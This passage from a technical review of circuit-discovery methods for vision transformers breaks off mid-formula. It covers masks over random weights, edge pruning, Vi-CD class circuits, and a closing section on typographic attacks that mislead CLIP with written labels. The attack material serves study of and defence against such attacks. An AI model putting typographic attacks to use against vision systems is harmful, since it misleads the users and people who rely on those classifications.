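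For the keep-only test, Wang and colleagues used 40 images from each category to find the neurons that appeared most often in its paths. They kept the top five in each layer, 60 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in total, and set the rest to zero. The model then classified the category's remaining ten images with 54.1% accuracy. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%. The two methods differed far less than in the deletion test, where removing the most active neurons had almost no effect. The tests aren't exactly comparable, since the deletion test selects one neuron per layer for each image and the keep-only test selects five per layer for each category. Still, the results suggest that success at deletion is a poor guide to how well the selected neurons work alone.

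The 54.1% also needs a control for false alarms. The network ran with zebra neurons on zebra photographs, and those neurons might push it towards "zebra" whatever the image shows. Running the same neurons on horse photographs would reveal this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. They found that keeping more than five neurons per layer lowered accuracy. If the selected neurons were reproducing the model's computation, adding more of the model should generally have helped.

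Later studies have also run channel circuits alone. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) set every channel outside a category's circuit to zero in ResNet-101. Circuits made of the highest-scoring channels reached at most 83% accuracy, with 70% of the channels kept. Circuits restricted to channels that the search selected consistently from random subsets of the images reached 95% with 34%. Both figures exceed the full network's 78%, so neither kind of circuit reproduces its behaviour exactly. The test again included only images of the circuit's own category. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores links between learned features in CLIP by activation times gradient. Keeping the circuit and adding back 3–4% of the features outside it nearly restored the target's logit.

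## Learned masks, and circuits found in untrained networks

Training a mask adjusts all parts of a circuit together instead of scoring them one at a time. This freedom also means that training can produce a solution the original network never used.

### Weight masks on image classifiers

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained masks on two convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. One was a simple network with four convolutional layers, and the other was ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy. Their masks have one entry per weight, whereas Hamblin and colleagues pruned whole kernels. The simple network's layer sizes give 43,104 kernels and 390,496 weights, including those of the output layer.

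The trained weights stay frozen, and the method learns one number, $l_i$, for each weight $w_i$. At every training step it keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$ and otherwise sets it to zero. If $b_i$ is the resulting 0 or 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i ,$$

where $w \odot b$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry. The second term pushes every $l_i$ down, so a weight survives only if the task pushes back. All weights start with a 0.9 probability of being kept, and at the end the method keeps those above 0.5. Csordás and colleagues avoid fractional masks because a mask of 0.5 on a weight of 0.2 would create a weight of 0.1, which the trained network never had. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores the rounding.

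To find the weights that only one class needs, they trained a control mask on all ten classes and then ten more masks, each on data with one class missing. They kept the control's mask on the output layer so that the network could still predict the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in the simple network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell only a little. Without the weights for airplanes, the simple network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. It got better at recognising dogs when the weights for cats were removed.

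Csordás and colleagues conclude that each class depends heavily on weights of its own, but the size of the drop may exaggerate this dependence. With no airplanes in the training data, "airplane" is always the wrong answer, so the mask can lower the loss by removing weights that raise the airplane score, even if other classes use them a little. The mask therefore learns to suppress the airplane class as well as to remove weights the other nine classes don't need.

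The masks were stable, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.93 between two masks trained for the same pair of classes. Chance is unlikely to explain this similarity, but optimisation could produce the same artificial solution twice.

### Masks over random weights

An untrained network can perform a task if the right subset of its weights is kept, without any change to their values. Suppose a network computes its zebra score by adding the outputs of two untrained hidden units. Unit A outputs 2 for zebras and 1 for horses, and unit B outputs 1 for zebras and 2 for horses. Both animals score 3, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Deleting B leaves a score of 2 for zebras and 1 for horses, which separates them without any training of the weights.

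Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that this works in real networks. They drew the weights at random, froze them and trained only a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues later did. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An untrained network without a mask classifies about 10% of images correctly on either dataset.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Its method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training changes the scores but never the weights. A deleted weight's score can rise again if including the weight would have helped, so edge-popup, unlike ACDC, can restore weights it has deleted.

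| Data and network | Best accuracy with a mask over random weights | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 78.1% |

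In all of these best results, the random weights within a layer had the same size and differed only in sign. With ordinary random weights, the Wide ResNet-50 reached 68.0% accuracy. Its best subnetwork kept 30% of the weights, or 20.6 million, and was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million.

Untrained transformers also contain subnetworks that can perform a task. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying different masks to one random layer. With trained word embeddings, it reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

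These results are a serious problem for circuits found by training a mask for accuracy. If a mask can turn an untrained network into a good ImageNet classifier, then finding a subnetwork that recognises zebras in a trained network doesn't show that the network uses that subnetwork to recognise them.

### Small circuits that compute something else

The problem also occurs in trained networks, which contain more useful parts for the mask to select. The clearest evidence comes from language models that researchers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, in the hope of making them easier to interpret. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), Gao and colleagues originally found that, on simple tasks, circuits in these weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models of the same quality. A replication in 2026 also found that weight-sparse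 models usually had smaller circuits, and that the circuits looked interpretable, but further tests showed that these circuits could be inaccurate descriptions of the model.

In the first test, the mask had to make the model do an absurd version of a normal task. The normal task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the absurd version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The normal task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar result, but 30 is still very few for something the model had no reason to learn.

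Other tests compared how components behave in a circuit and in the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit kept the head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active only on names. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

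The last test used sentences about two people, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so the right pronoun could be found from either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researchers trained 100 masks, and 77 reached a low enough loss on the man-and-woman sentences. Many of these 77 circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

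An image circuit could fail in the same way. If all the zebras in the images used for the search stand on grass and all the horses stand in stables, a mask could keep the parts of the network that detect grass and drop those that detect stripes. The circuit would look accurate until someone tested it on a zebra in a stable.

### Which safeguards help

Freezing the weights is necessary but doesn't answer the objection, since Zhou and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues froze their weights too. They also tested their masks on held-out images. Such tests can show that a mask hasn't merely memorised its training examples, but a newly built classifier can generalise as well as one already in the network. Held-out images are more informative if they distinguish between the rules a circuit might be using, as the same-gender sentences did.

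Csordás and colleagues used a different check, applying the mask to about half of a network's layers and leaving the rest intact. If the masked layers had started to compute something new, the intact layers probably could not have used it. Accuracy fell only a little in every case, including the simple CIFAR-10 network, except for a very large network trained on addition. This is reasonable evidence that masking had not changed the computation much, though a masked half that computed the same intermediate result in a different way would also pass. Csordás and colleagues also argued that masks over random weights do best on easy data such as MNIST, but Ramanujan and colleagues reached 73.3% on ImageNet, which weakens this argument.

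A more direct remedy is to train the mask to match the full model's output instead of the correct label. In the example with units A and B, the full network scores both animals at 3. A circuit that scores them at 2 and 1 is a better classifier but a worse match, so the new objective penalises it. The circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes. But two different mechanisms can give the same answers on the images used in the search, so this remedy needs varied images as well.

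Zhang used this objective on DeiT-III, a vision transformer with the same layers and heads as ViT-B. The masks cover 74,160 nodes, including individual MLP neurons, but not the edges between nodes. Zhang trained a mask for each class so that the circuit reproduces whether the full model predicts that class. The training set contains images of the class and an equal number of other images, which guard against false positives. Every node outside the circuit is set to its average activation.

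Zhang also corrected for LayerNorm, the operation that rescales a transformer's activations before each attention or MLP block. If LayerNorm normally divides by 10 and removing most nodes lowers this divisor to 2, a surviving signal of 1 becomes 0.5 instead of 0.1. This amplification can let a few weak nodes make up for the many that are missing. Zhang's clamp stops the divisor from falling below its value in the full model. In the replication on weight-sparse language models, fixing the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger, so they had been small partly because of this amplification.

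The resulting circuits matched the model's yes-or-no answer on about 90% of held-out images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. They were still large after Zhang trimmed them so that circuits from different models were equally faithful, with the average circuit containing 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,100.

Zhang then tested the circuits on a task the masks had not been trained for. Removing 70% of the model's weights without retraining badly damaged performance on some classes, with accuracy on American alligators falling from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Over 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at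 most 42%. A circuit assembled from parts that the model doesn't use for alligators would be unlikely to pass this test. The test shows that the circuits contain nodes their classes depend on, but it can't show that a circuit combines those nodes the way the full model does.

### The same search on a randomised model

Running the same search on an untrained network measures how much of a result the search can produce by itself. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this with ResNet-50 in *Break It Down*. They trained the network to find the odd one out among four images of simple shapes. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The network could have learned "inside" and "touching" separately or memorised the combination.

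Lepori and colleagues trained a weight mask to keep only the weights needed for "inside". If the network handles the two relations separately, this subnetwork should do better on examples that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching". Removing it from the full network should have the opposite effect. They repeated the test for both parts of three such rules, which also involved the number of shapes. Most results fitted the expected pattern, but for three of the six subnetworks in ResNet-50 they did not differ significantly from those in a randomly initialised model.

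One of these three, the subnetwork for number in the task that combined number and touching, had shown little sign of the pattern even before this comparison. For the other two, any sign of it could have come from the search and the architecture alone. Those two may still be real, because the study used only three trained networks per task and could have missed a difference. Lepori and colleagues had also planned to include a vision transformer, but left it out because it never reached 90% accuracy on the tasks.

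### How far edge pruning meets the objection

Edge pruning already has most of these safeguards. It freezes the model's weights, trains the masks to match the full model's output, and tests the circuit on separate data. Removed edges carry activations from a corrupted input instead of zeros, which should also keep the residual stream near its normal size, so that LayerNorm amplifies it less. Bhaskar and colleagues used edge pruning to recover the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

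Its masks are also much coarser than weight masks. An edge carries the whole output of a head or MLP block, so the search can't rewire the inside of a component. One can estimate how much freedom this removes. Choosing a fraction $k$ of $n$ items takes at most

$$n\big[-k\log_2 k - (1-k)\log_2(1-k)\big]$$

bits. For the 69 million weights of Wide ResNet-50 with 30% kept, this is about 61 million bits. For the graph of ViT-B with 2,041 edges and 10% kept, it is about 960. That is far too little to specify an ImageNet classifier from nothing, but a class circuit only has to make one narrow distinction, and 960 bits might be enough to rig that.

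Edge pruning's design lacks one safeguard, a test on a randomised model. An untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, so almost any circuit would match that output and the search would seem to succeed. A better control gives the search a target that the network doesn't compute. One could train the masks on a randomised ViT-B to match the outputs of the trained one, or train them on the intact model to answer "teapot" for zebras. If these searches reach a low loss with nearly as few edges as the real one, the real circuit's small size means little.

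### What an experiment on a vision transformer would need

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied edge pruning to a vision transformer. Zhang's masks select nodes rather than edges. Żukowska and colleagues select edges but test them one at a time, and they compare their method with EAP, EAP-IG and random edges, not with edge pruning.

Their work supplies much of what an experiment would need. The graph with 2,041 edges would keep memory use manageable because it has one shared attention input per layer. In ViT-B/16, that gives 25 receiving nodes, and storing a separate input for each takes about 15 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision. With separate query, key and value inputs, there are 445 receiving nodes, which take about 269 megabytes.

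The image pairs could come from ForAug, the dataset Żukowska and colleagues use, which contains ImageNet photographs with and without their main object. They search with images of a single class, but edge pruning would need other classes as well. Suppose the model gives "zebra" a probability of 99% on one photograph and 91% on another, with the rest going to "horse". A circuit that output 95% zebra and 5% horse for every image would have an average KL divergence from the model of only about 0.02. Its divergence would be much higher if the training set also included images of horses and kitchens.

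Żukowska and colleagues prefer the logit difference to KL divergence, partly because most vision classifiers lack the fixed vocabulary of a language model. This matters less for ViT-B, whose classifier always has the same 1,000 outputs. To use KL divergence with CLIP, one would first have to fix a list of categories.

The finished circuits should be tested on images that the search never used, including zebras on unfamiliar backgrounds. On these images, each circuit should succeed and fail where the model does. The circuits should also be tested with LayerNorm's divisors held at their original values. Comparing them with Vi-CD's circuits at the same number of edges would show whether training the masks together works better than testing edges in sequence. The controls with impossible targets would show how much of any improvement came from the search creating behavior that the model doesn't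 have.

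## Class circuits in ViT-B and OpenCLIP

Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery) applies ACDC's edge-by-edge search to vision transformers. Żukowska and colleagues present it as the first search for circuits of edges in these models. They tested it on two models, each with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. One is a ViT-B trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The other is OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP. OpenCLIP has no built-in classifier, so they compared its vector for each image with its vectors for the category names and took the closest name as the answer.

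For each category, Vi-CD looks for a class circuit, which is a set of edges that lets the model still classify photographs of that category correctly when all other edges carry activations from a corrupted image. The results therefore depend heavily on how one removes the object from the picture.

### Taking the object out of the photograph

Vi-CD uses images that Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) built in *ForAug* for a different purpose. They wanted to train classifiers on familiar objects in unfamiliar places, so they separated the objects in ImageNet's photographs from their backgrounds. Their procedure has four steps for each photograph.

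1. A segmentation model outlines the object that a prompt describes, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse". Broader prompts can add up to two more outlines.
2. An inpainting model removes the outlined region and fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. Six ImageNet classifiers process each cut-out object on a grey background, and each filled-in background.
4. The program keeps the outline with the highest score.

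The score is

$$\log \bar p_{\text{obj}} + \log(1 - \bar p_{\text{bg}}) + 2 \log\big(1 - |r - 0.1|\big).$$

Here $\bar p_{\text{obj}}$ is the average probability the classifiers assign to the correct category when they process the object, $\bar p_{\text{bg}}$ is the same for the background, and $r$ is the object's size divided by the background's. Suppose one outline covers a whole zebra, with $\bar p_{\text{obj}} = 0.9$, $\bar p_{\text{bg}} = 0.05$ and $r = 0.3$, and scores −0.60. Another outline misses the head, which stays visible in the background, so $\bar p_{\text{obj}} = 0.85$, $\bar p_{\text{bg}} = 0.3$ and $r = 0.25$. It scores −0.84, so the program keeps the first outline.

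This procedure suits a circuit search because inpainting leaves a natural-looking picture. The background check also means a circuit with no edges should rarely give the right answer.

On average, 91% of an outline's area falls inside the boxes people drew around the objects. The outlines find 98.2% of these boxes in photographs with one object, but only 66.8% in photographs with four. If the inpainting misses one zebra in a herd, the corrupted image still contains evidence of a zebra, and edges outside the circuit can carry that evidence. The score penalises such backgrounds, but it is only used to pick the best of up to three outlines, so some of these backgrounds may remain.

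### The search and its settings

For each category, Żukowska and colleagues use 128 photographs that the full model classifies correctly, along with their inpainted versions. OpenCLIP gets only about 57% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, so this filter removes many of the harder ones. They use the 2,041-edge graph, in which all the heads in a layer share one input. Vi-CD tests and deletes the edges one at a time, as ACDC does.

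The published formula for this step gives each kept edge the sender's output on the clean image. If that meant the output in an undisturbed run, only the 157 edges that enter the model's output could affect the result, so Vi-CD presumably uses the sender's current output, as ACDC does.

ACDC normally measures the effect by KL divergence, but Vi-CD uses what Żukowska and colleagues call the target logit difference. They don't give a formula for it, so it could be the change in the target category's own score or the change in its lead over other categories. If the target is zebra and an edge lowers the horse score without affecting the zebra score, the search would delete the edge under the first definition but could keep it under the second.

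They set a separate threshold for each category and model, aiming for the smallest circuit that keeps over 80% of the full model's performance. For zebras, the threshold is 0.0551 in ViT-B and 0.000457 in OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's is about 120 times smaller, probably because its scores are similarities between vectors and vary much less. (One sentence in the appendix mistakenly describes keeping the edges below the threshold rather than those above it.) Because the thresholds were chosen to meet the 80% requirement, the finding is how few edges the circuits needed, not how well they performed.

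The search also has a limit of 900 visited nodes. The graph has only 170 nodes, so the limit would never apply if it counts each node once. If it counts edges, the search would have tested only 44% of them, which is hard to reconcile with circuits that keep fewer than 10% of the edges.

The number of categories in the benchmark is also unclear. The main text says that Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for every ImageNet class. The appendix says that they did so for every class in Imagenette, a subset of ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and lists thresholds for 20 classes: the ten in Imagenette, zebras, tabby cats and eight breeds of dog. One search for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about two million patched runs per model, each on 128 photographs, so the shorter list is more plausible. But that list is incomplete, because the paper also uses circuits for three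 kinds of gun that are not on it.

### Ten times fewer edges than EAP-IG

On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified nearly all the target photographs correctly with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. The full model classifies all of these photographs correctly because the filter removed any it got wrong. Żukowska and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG and a random selection of edges on the same graph. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD to reach similar accuracy, while EAP's accuracy stayed close to that of random selection at every circuit size. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD also reached high accuracy with very few edges, while the other methods stayed at low accuracy until they kept a much larger share.

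A tenfold difference in the number of edges can't hold at every level of accuracy. If Vi-CD needs 9% of the edges, a method that needs ten times as many keeps 90% of the graph, which is hardly a circuit. The tenfold figure must come either from comparisons like this or from circuits with well below 10% of the edges.

Errors in the gradient probably explain part of the gap. EAP's estimates are least reliable for large changes, and removing a whole animal is a large change at many patches. Averaging the gradient helps, since EAP-IG did better than EAP throughout. However, using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference, so having too few steps doesn't explain why EAP-IG still did so much worse than Vi-CD.

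Another likely cause is that EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact network, whereas Vi-CD tests each edge after deleting others. At an OR gate, Vi-CD therefore keeps only one input, while EAP-IG may keep both. This makes Vi-CD's circuit smaller but less complete. Żukowska and colleagues don't report how much removing only a class circuit lowers a model's accuracy.

Ranking edges by their true patching effects would separate these two causes. Hanna and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, measuring the effects one edge at a time in the intact network. Such a ranking has no gradient error, but it doesn't account for how edges interact. On a graph with 2,041 edges, it would take about as long as Vi-CD. If it produced circuits as small as Vi-CD's, gradient errors would explain the gap. If it did no better than EAP-IG, Vi-CD's advantage would come from testing edges in sequence.

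The way researchers turn scores into a circuit also affects the result. Hanna and colleagues found that building backward from the output gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. Żukowska and colleagues don't say which approach they used for EAP and EAP-IG.

They also measure success by accuracy, which favours circuits without edges that lower the right answer's score. Suppose four edges change the zebra's lead over the horse by 5, −4, 2 and 1, and the circuit has room for two. A method that ranks edges by absolute effect keeps the first two, for a total of 1. A method that keeps only helpful edges picks the 5 and the 2, for a total of 7. The second circuit is more accurate, but it leaves out one of the strongest influences on the model's decision. If Vi-CD's criterion counts only drops in the target's score, it will delete edges like the −4, which may explain some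 of its advantage over EAP-IG.

The benchmark is good evidence that ACDC's search works on image models and that plain EAP is a poor choice for this graph. The size of the advantage is less certain, because it may combine the effects of a better search, a different criterion and a different way of assembling the circuit.

### Logit difference or KL divergence

Żukowska and colleagues also tried KL divergence, with 15 thresholds for each criterion and model. They plot the accuracy and size of the resulting circuits for each category, but don't name an overall winner. They prefer the logit difference partly because it relates directly to the model's decision about one category.

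In language models, whether a task-specific measure or KL divergence works better depends on the task. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to recover circuits that other researchers had already found by hand. A task-specific measure worked well for completing the documentation of a Python function, but the logit difference did worse than KL divergence for completing a sentence with the right name.

The comparison on OpenCLIP may also depend on how the similarities were scaled. The thresholds for KL divergence ranged from 0.00000005 to 0.00002. Such tiny values suggest that Żukowska and colleagues converted the raw similarities into probabilities, whereas CLIP models normally multiply them by about 100 first. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "zebra" and 0.15 with each of the other 999 names. The probability of "zebra" is 99.97% with the multiplication but only 0.12% without it, hardly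 more than that of any other name. Without the multiplication, KL divergence therefore gives nearly equal weight to all 1,000 categories, and the search would keep edges that matter to "teapot" almost as readily as edges that matter to "zebra". A poor result for KL divergence on OpenCLIP would then be weak evidence of how it performs with properly scaled scores.

### What accuracy on one category can hide

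Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its accuracy is close to the full model's. They also require the measure of faithfulness to differ from the pruning criterion, which is sensible because a circuit will usually score well on the measure used to build it.

Their test is strict in that it corrupts every edge outside the circuit. Some studies corrupt only the nodes outside it, which leaves the connections between the circuit's nodes intact. As *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out about a language circuit found by hand, this effectively adds edges the circuit isn't supposed to contain.

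But accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose that in the full model a zebra's stripes add 5 to the zebra score and the savannah behind it adds 3, for a total of 8. The horse score is 4. In the corrupted image the stripes are gone, so the zebra score is 3 and the model answers "horse". A circuit that carries only 2 of the 5 points from the stripes brings the zebra score to 5, and the answer is right again. If this happens in every photograph, the circuit's accuracy is 100%. By the normalised measure from language-model research, its faithfulness is only

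$$\frac{(5-4)-(3-4)}{(8-4)-(3-4)} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4.$$

The benchmark also uses only photographs of the target category, so it can't detect false positives. On a photograph of a horse, the zebra circuit would carry the horse's activations, and it could output "zebra" if it responds to four-legged animals in general. The patching does rule out a circuit that outputs "zebra" for every image, because when both inputs are the same inpainted image, every edge carries its normal value and the output is exactly the full model's.

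Zhang used a stricter measure for circuits in a similar vision transformer. Each test set had 50 images of the target class and 50 of other classes, and Zhang compared the circuit's yes-or-no answers with the full model's by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the full model agree, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each predicts the class. Suppose the full model classifies 48 of the 100 images as zebras and the circuit classifies all 100 as zebras. The circuit then has perfect accuracy on zebras, but $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.48, so kappa is zero.

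By this measure, Zhang's circuits were useful but far from perfect. The circuit for American alligators contained 16.7% of the model's nodes and had a kappa of 0.72. If the circuit and the model each answered yes half the time, this kappa would mean they agreed on 86% of the images. Vi-CD's near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that its circuits would do better, because nobody has reported their kappa.

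The photographs also exclude the model's mistakes, so the test can't show whether a circuit reproduces them.

### The background stays in the picture

Inpainting leaves the background unchanged, so edges that respond only to the savannah are excluded from the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want circuits that describe how the model recognises the object.

This is a reasonable goal, but it means that a class circuit doesn't explain the whole decision. *CIGMA*, which scores the attention heads of vision transformers, starts from the observation that these models often rely on background correlations. Nauen and colleagues measured how much the background matters with a test that pastes shrunken objects onto inpainted scenes. In some images the scene comes from the object's own photograph, and in others from a random one. Their ViT-B, trained without ForAug's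 mixed backgrounds, had these accuracies when the object was in the centre:

| Size of object in a 224-pixel image | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 37.9% | 14.0% |
| 84 pixels | 51.5% | 27.3% |
| 112 pixels | 64.7% | 46.3% |

Changing the background lowers accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, even though the object has been erased from both scenes. A background can therefore help the model even if it isn't enough to identify the category by itself. The gap may somewhat overstate this benefit, because the test cuts out objects by their rectangular boxes, and the edge of a box is more visible against an unfamiliar scene. The model also may not be the ViT-B that Żukowska and colleagues studied.

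In Vi-CD's test, the deleted edges still carry information about the savannah, which supplied 3 of the 5 points in the zebra example. A circuit with 10% of the edges therefore adds evidence of a zebra to a network that is otherwise processing the same scene without one, rather than recognising zebras on its own.

The separation of object and background isn't perfect either. Attention mixes patches from the first layer on, so the representation of a patch of grass can change when the zebra next to it disappears. The circuit could therefore include an edge that responds to grass near an animal, though not one that responds to grass alone.

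*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) corrupts the whole image, including the background, by replacing each patch with its own average colour. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, this brought a ViT-B/16's scores for the two animals to within 0.01 of each other. With such images, edges that carry the texture of the savannah could enter a zebra circuit, though edges that respond only to its colours might not. The study tested this corruption on one photograph and scored patches rather than edges, so it is unclear how well it would work in a circuit search.

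The choice of replacement activations can determine whether the search succeeds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers whose correct circuits they knew. It did poorly when it replaced the activations on deleted edges with activations from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For class circuits, the most useful experiment may be to run the search once with inpainted images and once with pixelated ones. Edges that appear only with the pixelated images would be candidates for carrying background cues.

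### Routes between components, not places

Vi-CD patches all positions together, so its circuits show how information moves between components but not at which positions. For example, an edge from a head in layer 3 to the MLP block in layer 8 could matter at the zebra's image patches, at the class token, or at both.

The token position is clear for some edges near the end of the network. If the classifier takes only the class token as input, the 157 edges that enter the output can matter only at that token. The same is true of the 156 edges that enter the last MLP block, because that block processes each position separately. These 313 edges make up 15% of the graph. Locating the rest would require repeating the patching at selected positions, which would be practical for a circuit of about 200 edges, even if the full position-specific graph is too large to search.

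### Related classes share edges

Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits in OpenCLIP by calculating the Jaccard similarity of the circuits' edges. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared far more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles, and had little overlap with the animal circuits.

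For comparison, two random circuits that each keep 10% of the edges would have a similarity of about 0.05, because they would share 1% of the graph's edges and together cover 19%. A difference in size also limits similarity. If one circuit has 200 edges and the other 400, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Zhang found the same pattern with learned masks over nodes and without inpainted images. The study covered 100 classes from 13 groups that Zhang had chosen before the search, and circuits within a group overlapped more than circuits from different groups. The pattern therefore probably doesn't come from Vi-CD's search or its corrupted images.

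The overlap doesn't show how the model distinguishes similar classes. Inpainting removes the whole dog from a photograph of a Pembroke corgi, so edges that help detect any dog change as much as edges that detect breed-specific features. The same is true for a Cardigan corgi, so the two circuits should share many edges. Finding the edges that distinguish the breeds would require image pairs that differ only in whether the dog is a Pembroke or a Cardigan, and most of the shared edges would probably drop out of the resulting circuit.

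### Joining two circuits

If class circuits are separate parts of the model, joining two of them should produce a circuit that recognises both classes. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP. They ran the search 20 times for each of the ten Imagenette classes, with a new sample of photographs each time, and kept the circuits with over 80% accuracy. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, they then made eight unions, each combining all the edges of one circuit from each class. They tested the unions on images of both classes and compared them with random circuits of similar size. They report that the unions could classify images from both classes without further training.

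This partly addresses false alarms, since a circuit that output "tench" for any object would misclassify the parachutes. However, the Imagenette classes are easy to tell apart, so a union of circuits for two corgi breeds would be a harder test.

The result is weaker evidence that circuits combine like building blocks. Adding any edges to the tench circuit restores more of the original model, which already classifies both classes well. On a photograph of a tench, the parachute circuit's edges carry activations from that same photograph, so there is little reason to expect them to do much harm. A random circuit of the same size is too easy a control because it lacks a working circuit for either class. A better control would be the tench circuit plus as many random edges as the parachute circuit adds. If that also recognised parachutes, the result would not depend on the parachute circuit's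 particular edges.

In a second experiment, Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that handle two classes from the start. They ran each search eight times, with half of the photographs from each class. They checked whether each edge also appeared in the circuits for the first class, the second, both or neither. For every pair of classes, most edges appeared in both. They conclude that the model uses the same pathways to tell two classes apart as it does to recognise each one.

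The counting method makes this result more likely. An edge counts as belonging to a class if it appeared in any run for that class. Repeated runs return somewhat different edges, so the pooled set for each class is larger than any single circuit, and an edge can easily appear in both sets.

Some of the shared edges may also have little to do with either class. In Zhang's vision transformer, 2.66% of the nodes appeared in at least 90 of the 100 class circuits, about 14 times as many as expected in random circuits of the same sizes. The model probably uses nodes like these to classify almost any image. One could test this in OpenCLIP by comparing a circuit for tench and parachutes with the pools for two other classes, such as churches and golf balls. If the overlap were nearly as large, most of the shared edges would be ones the model uses to recognise objects in general.

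## Circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP

If someone tapes a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. This is a typographic attack, in which words in an image override what else the image shows. Goh and colleagues first described it in 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such attacks lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. A word in a picture is often a good clue to the picture's caption, so learning to read probably helps CLIP match images with text during training.

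Typographic attacks suit circuit research because the behaviour is narrow and adding text to a photograph gives a matched pair of images, with and without the text. Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by disabling it. If the circuit carries the written word to the output, disabling it should stop the attack without affecting how the model recognises objects.

### Traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them

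Rajaram and colleagues asked CLIP whether traffic lights were red or green when text on the picture named the opposite colour. To look for the channels that detect the text, they used cross-layer attribution, which selects channels by their influence on neighbouring layers. The search needed only 50 images. Their dataset included ordinary ImageNet photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them, so that the text appeared without a real traffic light.

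They then set the selected channels to zero, trying three layers and a range of circuit sizes. Removing 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised accuracy on attacked images from 3% to 87%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so the edited network must still be recognising the colour of most lights.

However, the test covers only one object and two colours. Rajaram and colleagues don't report how well the edited model classified traffic lights without text, or whether removing random channels would also have helped. The 87% appears to be the best result from the layers and sizes they tried.

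They don't name the version of CLIP either. They describe channels, layers numbered 2 to 4 and residual connections between matching channels, which suggests that its image encoder is a convolutional ResNet. The other studies of this attack use vision transformers.

### Steering along an attack circuit

Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to look for attack circuits in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They reversed the usual roles of the two images, using the image with text as the clean input, because it elicits the behaviour under study, and the same image without text as the corrupted input. Edges that carry only information about the object change little between the two runs, so the search tends to remove them.

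Żukowska and colleagues tried 29 words, each as one large piece of text, many small ones, or text along the border. The words differed greatly in strength. With border text, "orange" became the model's top answer for 83.2% of images, while "projectile" never did. The researchers say they extracted circuits for 13 effective words, though their detailed results list only 12.

To disable a circuit, they remove the part of its activations that the text seems to add. For each component $j$, they record its output on images with and without text, scale each output to length 1, and average the differences. This gives a direction $v_{j,p}$ for every token position $p$. If $h_p$ is the component's output at that position, steering changes it to

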